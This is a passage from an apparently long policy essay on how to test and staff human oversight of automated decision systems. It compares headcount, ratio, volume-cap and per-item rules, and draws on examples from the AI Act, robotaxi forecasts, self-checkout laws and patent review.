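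Override rates come from the same logs, but they are hard to interpret and would be easy to manipulate if the inspector set a target. Norwick could tell its supervisor to overturn a few borderline results each day that nobody would contest, or set the software to propose some obviously bad ones. A more reliable check would be to have someone else slowly review a random sample of the decisions the supervisor approved. If the second reviewer wanted to reverse many of them, the supervisor was probably going too fast. But professionals disagree, so the inspector would also need to know how often two slow reviewers reach different conclusions.

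Inspectors can test an overseer most directly by slipping cases with known mistakes into the ordinary flow and counting how many the overseer catches. With 100 planted errors, the measured catch rate is accurate to within about ten percentage points. Those 100 cases would be a heavy burden for a supervisor with 240 applications a day but hardly noticeable at 160,000 a week, so the test adds proportionally the least work where the risk of hurried review is greatest. Someone must also withdraw the planted cases before a real employer acts on them.

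If the firm chooses the planted errors, it can pick easy ones. If it knows the date of the test, it can bring in a second overseer or send less work through that day. An inspector could avoid both problems by supplying the cases and spreading them over several unannounced weeks. The cases would have to look real, or overseers would learn to recognise them and relax in between. Errors planted only in the overseer's queue would not test decisions that never reach a person, so the inspector would also need to plant some before the software sorts its cases.

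All these tests depend on access to the firm's records. Seven driverless vehicle companies refused to tell a US senator how often their vehicles needed remote help, and U.S. Bank withheld the reason for its quota from a regulator with the power to examine the bank. An inspector who relies on the firm's summaries is likely to see only what the firm chose to measure.

### Testing oversight under the AI Act

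*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* is the fullest proposal for testing the human oversight required by Article 14 of the AI Act, but it is still a sketch. Its checklist might include whether someone has warned the overseers about relying too much on the system, whether they have had suitable training, and whether there is a stop button. It could also set a maximum length for oversight tasks. Norwick could satisfy all of these items and still leave its supervisor twelve seconds per application.

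At the other extreme, researchers would watch overseers work with a system for a set period and record whether they noticed bad outputs, stepped in when necessary and corrected the decisions that needed correcting. They could also compare different ways of organising the work. This would provide real evidence, but it needs specialists, and a result from one workplace may not apply to another. The paper therefore suggests combining the two methods, using an experiment where a checklist gives no clear answer.

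Part of the difficulty is that fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once, so the tester may not know which decisions the overseer should have reversed. Until there are concrete standards, according to the paper, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a firm can always argue afterwards that it chose the best one available. Small firms without a compliance department may instead avoid using AI because they can't tell what the law requires.

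The paper leaves open how often to repeat a test, but mentions system updates and staff changes as possible occasions. Growth in volume should also prompt a retest. On the earlier detection curve, Norwick's supervisor catches far fewer errors at four seconds a decision than at sixty, with the same software and training. A certificate earned in the slower year would therefore not show whether the supervisor could still catch errors at the faster pace. A certificate that stated the volume at which the overseers passed, and lapsed when the firm exceeded it, would work as a volume cap. Norwick could raise the cap by hiring another supervisor or by showing that its current one could still find the errors at the new pace.

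## How much employment each kind of rule sustains

Norwick's supervisors catch errors and earn wages. The number of supervisors Norwick must employ depends mostly on what the rule counts. When output grows sixteenfold, the required staff can stay at about four or rise into the hundreds.

### Sixteen times the output

Norwick starts with 10,000 decisions a week and one round-the-clock post, which takes 4.2 full-time workers to fill. The table shows the legal minimum staffing once Norwick handles 160,000 decisions a week.

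| Rule | Norwick's version | Full-time workers required |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount rule | One supervisor on duty | 4.2 |
| Ratio rule | One supervisor per copy of the software, with sixteen copies | 67 |
| Ratio rule | The same, but with one copy running sixteen times as fast | 4.2 |
| Volume cap | 10,000 decisions a week per post | 67 |
| Per-item rule | At least one minute for each decision | 67 |
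| Per-item rule | A signature that takes two seconds | 2.2 |
| Adequacy standard | The regulator accepts 15 seconds per decision | 17 |
| Adequacy standard | The regulator insists on five minutes | 333 |

Under the signature rule, employment grows in proportion to output, but from almost nothing. At 10,000 decisions a week, signing at two seconds each takes about five and a half hours of work a week.

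The adequacy standard allows the widest range of employment levels, and for now the European version guarantees no jobs. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) interprets Article 14 of the AI Act as requiring that a person be able to override the system, not that a person be present. The paper predicts that until the duties start in December 2027, contracts, if anything, will determine whether the human fallback is real. Norwick's customers could therefore demand more supervisors than the law requires, but they would probably have to pay for them.

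Some American bills specify the work a reviewer must do, and such a requirement can sustain more jobs than any rule in the table. *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?* (Khan, 2026) describes a California bill under which anyone who uses an algorithm's recommendation to hire, fire or promote must corroborate it independently and compile their own evidence. If that took half an hour per applicant, Norwick's customers would need 2,000 reviewers in total. By contrast, a 2025 Virginia law on criminal justice decisions requires only "human involvement".

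In 2025, Illinois barred AI from replacing community college teachers and mental health professionals, according to Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026). Because such a law reserves whole jobs for people, employment under it should follow the number of students and patients, unless colleges make their classes bigger.

### What a merger does to the count

A merger can reduce the number of jobs a headcount rule supports while output stays the same. If sixteen firms each handle 10,000 decisions a week, a rule of one supervisor per firm supports 67 jobs. If one firm buys the other fifteen and handles all the decisions in a single operation, the rule supports 4.2 jobs. At $10,080 a week for each post, the buyer saves about $7.9 million a year. A rule based on the number of sites gives a firm the same reason to close all but one of its sites.

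A merger can also cut jobs under a ratio rule, because of rounding. If the rule requires one supervisor for every three copies, sixteen firms with one copy each need sixteen supervisors on duty, but a merged firm with all sixteen copies needs only six. A minimum time per decision avoids this problem because the total minutes required are the same whoever owns the software.

### Three ways to count the jobs

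Arguments about oversight jobs often mix up three measures:

- overseers per unit of output, which shows how thinly firms spread their staff
- total overseers, which shows how many people have the work
- overseers compared with the workers displaced, which shows how far the new jobs replace the old ones.

The total number of robotaxi overseers could rise sharply while the other two measures get worse. Goldman Sachs' *Robotaxis Are Forecast to Become a $400 Billion Market in 2035* (2026) forecasts that the world's commercial fleet will grow from roughly 7,000 vehicles in 2025 to 1 million in 2030 and 6 million in 2035, and that the number of vehicles per human supervisor will rise from 6 to 26. Together, these forecasts imply that the number of remote workers will grow from about 1,200 to about 230,000.

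Each Waymo car covered about 1,330 miles a week in February 2026. At an assumed average of 20 miles an hour, that is 67 hours of driving, enough work for 1.7 full-time drivers.

| | 2025 | 2035 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis | 7,000 | 6 million |
| Robotaxis per remote worker | 6 | 26 |
| Remote workers | 1,200 | 230,000 |
| Full-time drivers the same driving would take | 12,000 | 10 million |
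| Drivers per remote worker | 10 | 43 |

Remote jobs would have grown almost 200-fold, but there would be only one for every 43 of the 10 million jobs that the driving would once have required. Not all of those 10 million would be lost jobs, since cheap robotaxis would attract people who now drive themselves or stay at home. Goldman Sachs estimates that about $440 billion of American economic activity is open to disruption, but that figure combines drivers' earnings with possible falls in car sales. Wong thinks it is too early to know whether new jobs will offset the lost driving work.

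The 230,000 figure is rough because it applies a ratio from a model of American costs to a worldwide fleet. BCG expects only 700,000 to 3 million robotaxis by 2035, which would mean 27,000 to 115,000 remote jobs at 26 cars per worker. Another forecast from Goldman Sachs starts from three cars per operator instead of six, and reaches 10 in 2030 and 35 by 2040. If the forecast of 26 cars per worker counts only people on duty, filling the posts around the clock would take about 970,000 workers. But Waymo already has 43 cars per assistant on duty, more than the 26 forecast for 2035.

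A binding ratio would greatly change these totals. Wong reports a separate Goldman projection of 3.1 million robotaxis in China by 2035. At 26 cars per remote worker, that fleet would need about 119,000 workers. If China fully enforced its one-to-three ratio, the fleet would need over a million safety officers.

### Can the law keep people in work?

Some economists expect legal duties to preserve a role for people even after AI can do most tasks. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, divides work into execution, which produces a first version, and evaluation, which judges whether it is right. Let e be the share of an occupation's tasks that are execution, and s the human labour each of those still needs. Let r be the fraction of evaluation labour that stays human because firms cannot fully delegate certification and liability. The human labour needed per unit of output is

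H = e·s + (1 − e)·r

Suppose an occupation has e = 0.6, s = 1 and r = 0.5, so that H is 0.8. If AI takes over all the execution, s falls to zero and H falls to 0.2. This removes three-quarters of the work, but the other quarter remains however good the AI becomes. If lower costs then quadruple demand, the occupation employs as many people as before.

This result depends on r staying fixed, which Gan assumes. A rule setting a minimum time per item would keep r fixed, but a headcount rule fixes the number of people, so r shrinks as output grows. If output grew sixteenfold, r would fall from 0.5 to about 0.03.

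Even a rule that keeps the number of reviews proportional to output may not preserve the amount of work in each review. Gan finds that ICLR, a machine-learning conference, has kept to about four reviews per paper since 2021, but that the reviews have become shorter since 2022 and the reviewers less confident.

*Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (2026) is more optimistic. It scores occupations on how far AI could replace them and finds that even the most exposed, such as data scientists and editors, score well below full substitution. It predicts that the human in the loop will become "a permanent, legally mandated feature of the labor market". But a risk penalty built into the model caps the scores, so they can't show whether firms will face that penalty in practice.

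Rinehart (2026), in *Human-by-Law*, also expects law to determine how deeply AI changes the economy. About a fifth of American jobs require formal certification, and seven states passed laws in the past year that require human involvement in insurance decisions. These requirements are barriers to full automation, but a licence restricts who may do the work but not how much each person may do, so a profession can keep its monopoly while employing fewer people.

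On the pessimistic side, *Some Simple Economics of AGI* calls the present arrangement unstable. It predicts that firms will end up with people setting the goals, machines doing the work and a "shrinking, over-leveraged layer of humans" answering for the results. Experts would speed this up by turning their knowledge into training data for their replacements. The economist Anton Korinek, quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), goes further and predicts that if AI matches human abilities across the board, "labor itself becomes optional for the economy". A staffing rule might then be the only reason to hire an overseer.

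The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo argues, according to Fortune (2026), that computing power will stay scarce and go to the most valuable problems, which would leave many ordinary jobs to people. Average wages could rise, though labour's relative role would shrink. If he is right, most workers would not need an oversight law to stay employed, but such a law would not stop the decline in labour's role.

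Brookings takes a more modest view of these laws, classing them as "brakes" that mainly give workers and governments time to adapt. A headcount rule could do that for a few years if it delayed the removal of the last driver or crew member. It would do less for workers whose jobs disappear because the remaining workers keep producing more.

### Where future overseers come from

Norwick can fill the sixteen posts a law requires only if enough people are able to do the job. In Gan's model, people learn to evaluate work by first doing it themselves as juniors. If AI does the junior work instead, the supply of experienced evaluators starts to fall only when the juniors who were not hired would have become senior, and the decline is slow. With 3.3 per cent of evaluators leaving each year, the supply would take about 21 years from that point to fall halfway to its new level.

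Nobody has yet tested this prediction, and Gan finds no sudden change since AI chatbots arrived. Employment in white-collar occupations that involve a lot of execution has grown more slowly in every period since 2012. If the prediction is right, volume-linked rules would become harder to obey just as they required more people, and regulators would face pressure to relax them.

### The make-work objection

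Keeping 67 workers instead of 4.2 would cost Norwick an additional $151,000 a week. Whether the extra jobs are make-work depends on what the additional workers find. On the earlier detection curve, with the software wrong 2 per cent of the time, they catch about 1,165 more errors a week at $130 each. If the software's error rate falls to 0.02 per cent, they catch about 12 more, at $13,000 each. In that case, if an error costs $10,000, as in the liability example, society would do better to let most of those errors through and compensate the victims.

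At that point the rule is a job subsidy of about $125,000 per worker per year, which Norwick pays and probably passes on to its customers. A government could subsidise more useful jobs instead, if subsidising jobs were its aim.

Leicht and Ball (2026), in *Betting on Humans*, argue more broadly against laws that freeze today's jobs in place. They cite research by Philippe Aghion and others that links strict employment protection in Europe to less innovation, fewer new firms and slower movement of workers between industries. They would instead shift some tax from payrolls to AI investment and prepare a subsidy for junior jobs in case AI displaces young workers.

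The European evidence applies only loosely to oversight ratios, because it mostly concerns the cost of dismissing people. A firm under a ratio rule may dismiss anyone as long as it keeps enough overseers for its output. But the ratio can still remove the reason to adopt a better machine. If Norwick's new software did twice the work and the law then required twice the supervisors, Norwick would save nothing on supervision, however accurate the software was.

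### What happened at the supermarket checkout

In September 2025, a ratio rule in Long Beach, California, began requiring supermarkets to have at least one employee for every three self-checkout machines. A union official quoted in LAist's *Long Beach is first city in the nation to impose new check-out* said some workers had been watching five or six, so a store with six machines might have had to double its self-checkout staff.

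Instead, ten of the 13 affected stores in a city survey said they had closed all their self-checkout lanes, the Long Beach Post reported. Some operators reported more staff at the checkouts, and union representatives said members' workloads had eased. Managers complained of longer queues, and some chains had become warier of opening stores in the city.

The self-checkout closures could mean more jobs, if stores opened staffed lanes, or merely slower service. The published account doesn't include job counts. It also can't isolate the effect of the ratio, because the same law limits self-checkout to 15 items, keeps locked goods out of it and lets people sue stores over violations. But the closures suggest that when a ratio makes a machine expensive enough to run, a firm may give it up, which neither the machine's inventor nor its overseer would have wanted.

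The number in such a rule can also depend more on politics than on measurement. In 2024 Rhode Island's Senate passed a bill that required one staffed checkout for every self-checkout, according to My Backyard News' *Senate OKs Lawson bill to establish limits on grocery self-checkouts*. The 2025 version required one for every two, according to My Backyard News' *Senate approves President Lawson bill to establish limits on grocery self-checkouts*. The law that the governor signed in 2026 requires one for every three. For a store with six self-checkouts, the requirement therefore fell from six staffed lanes to two before the rule took effect.

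The Rhode Island General Assembly's announcement, *President Lawson, Rep. Cotter bill to establish limits on grocery self-checkouts signed* (2026), gives no reason for choosing three, but quotes one sponsor, Megan Cotter, calling the law "a jobs issue". The law does not apply before 8 a.m. or after 8 p.m. and, according to Littler, takes effect on 1 January 2027. China's ratio for robotaxis has reportedly loosened too.

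### The case for tying staff to volume

Even after a required staff-to-machine ratio loosens from one-to-one to one-to-three, a store that adds machines needs more staff, which it would not under a fixed headcount per store. Legislators can also write such rules for specialised work. US laboratories may give one person at most 100 cell slides a day to screen by eye, and California sets minimum nurse-to-patient ratios.

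The economic argument for such a rule is that a careful firm can't easily hire more supervisors unless its rivals do too. If Norwick voluntarily employed 67 supervisors, a rival with one could undercut it. A rule that binds both firms removes the rival's advantage. It also keeps people available for emergencies like the Beijing hailstorm.

Another argument for tying staff to volume is that workers share in the growth from automation through additional jobs, whereas a headcount rule leaves the savings to owners and customers. Someone who thinks workers should get that share may accept some inefficiency, but should then defend the extra jobs as a way of sharing income rather than as a safety measure, because the safety argument for them fails once the machines are safe.

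### Letting the ratio follow the error rate

A regulator could meet much of the make-work objection by limiting missed errors and letting the staffing follow. Suppose it allows 50 missed errors in every 10,000 decisions, or 0.5 per cent. If the software's error rate is p, Norwick must review each decision long enough that

p × exp(−λt) ≤ 0.005

With λ = 0.5, the shortest permissible review is t = 2 ln(p / 0.005) minutes. Reviewing 160,000 decisions a week at that length requires the following staff.

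| Software's error rate | Minimum review time | Full-time workers required |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.8 minutes | 185 |
| 1% | 1.4 minutes | 92 |
| 0.6% | 22 seconds | 24 |
| 0.5% or less | None | None |

This rule starts out far stricter than a one-minute minimum. It protects applicants throughout and gives Norwick a good reason to improve its software, but it stops requiring any workers once the software meets the standard unaided. Adding a headcount rule would keep the original 4.2 workers.

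A legislature that wanted to keep more jobs could loosen the ratio more slowly than the software improves. If each halving of the error rate let a supervisor handle a quarter more decisions, a fall in that rate from 2 to 0.5 per cent would reduce the number of workers required from 67 to 43. Many of those 43 might have few errors to find, so this brings back some make-work, but the legislature chooses how much.

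Any such rule gives the firm a motive to find few errors, as U.S. Bank had when it stopped its tests. The regulator would therefore have to run the tests itself and tighten the ratio again when results got worse.

### Limiting the flow into review

Naito instead proposes capping the amount of work that reaches reviewers. An institution first plots its reviewers' daily workload against their missed defects, wrong approvals and later reversals. It then sets a limit, say 100 hours of review a week, safely below the workload at which errors start to rise, and uses planted errors to check that the limit still works. Work above the limit waits until the next week.

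The cap is measured in reviewers' hours rather than items, so nobody can get around it by packing more into each item, as Wachovia did with its alerts. A separate score estimates how much work each submission takes to review, using features a clerk could count, such as a patent application's claims, pages and cited references. Each feature above its median multiplies the score. With equal weights, an application with twice the median number of claims, pages and references scores 8, and one that exceeds none of the medians scores 1.

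Heavy submissions, and those beyond a person's allowance, must take a slower route in which a verified person waits for each one. Naito rejects a simple fee because rich applicants could pay it without noticing. With the slower route, they could still hire people to wait, but they would need more people for every additional batch.

The cap protects reviewers but does not keep the queue from growing. If submissions keep growing by a fixed percentage, the institution must admit an ever smaller share of them or let the backlog grow without limit. In Naito's simulations, which use assumed ranges for the unknowns, the design delays overload by a median of three years compared with better staffing and tools alone. In most runs, that advantage disappears if submitters learn to get around the score within about six years.

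Limits on volume also draw lawsuits, as Arizona's limit on train length did. In 2007 the US patent office adopted a rule that limited applicants to 25 claims as of right, no more than five of them independent. Opponents challenged it in court, and the office withdrew it in 2009.

A flow limit would affect jobs differently at a patent office and at Norwick. The patent office could keep the same examiners for years and let applicants wait. Norwick earns money only when it delivers a decision. If each decision took a minute to review, a cap on supervisors' hours would make its revenue depend on how many supervisors it had. It would keep hiring as long as another decision brought in more than it cost, including a dollar for supervision. If rivals abroad had no cap and charged 50 cents a decision, Norwick would lose its customers and its supervisors would lose their jobs.
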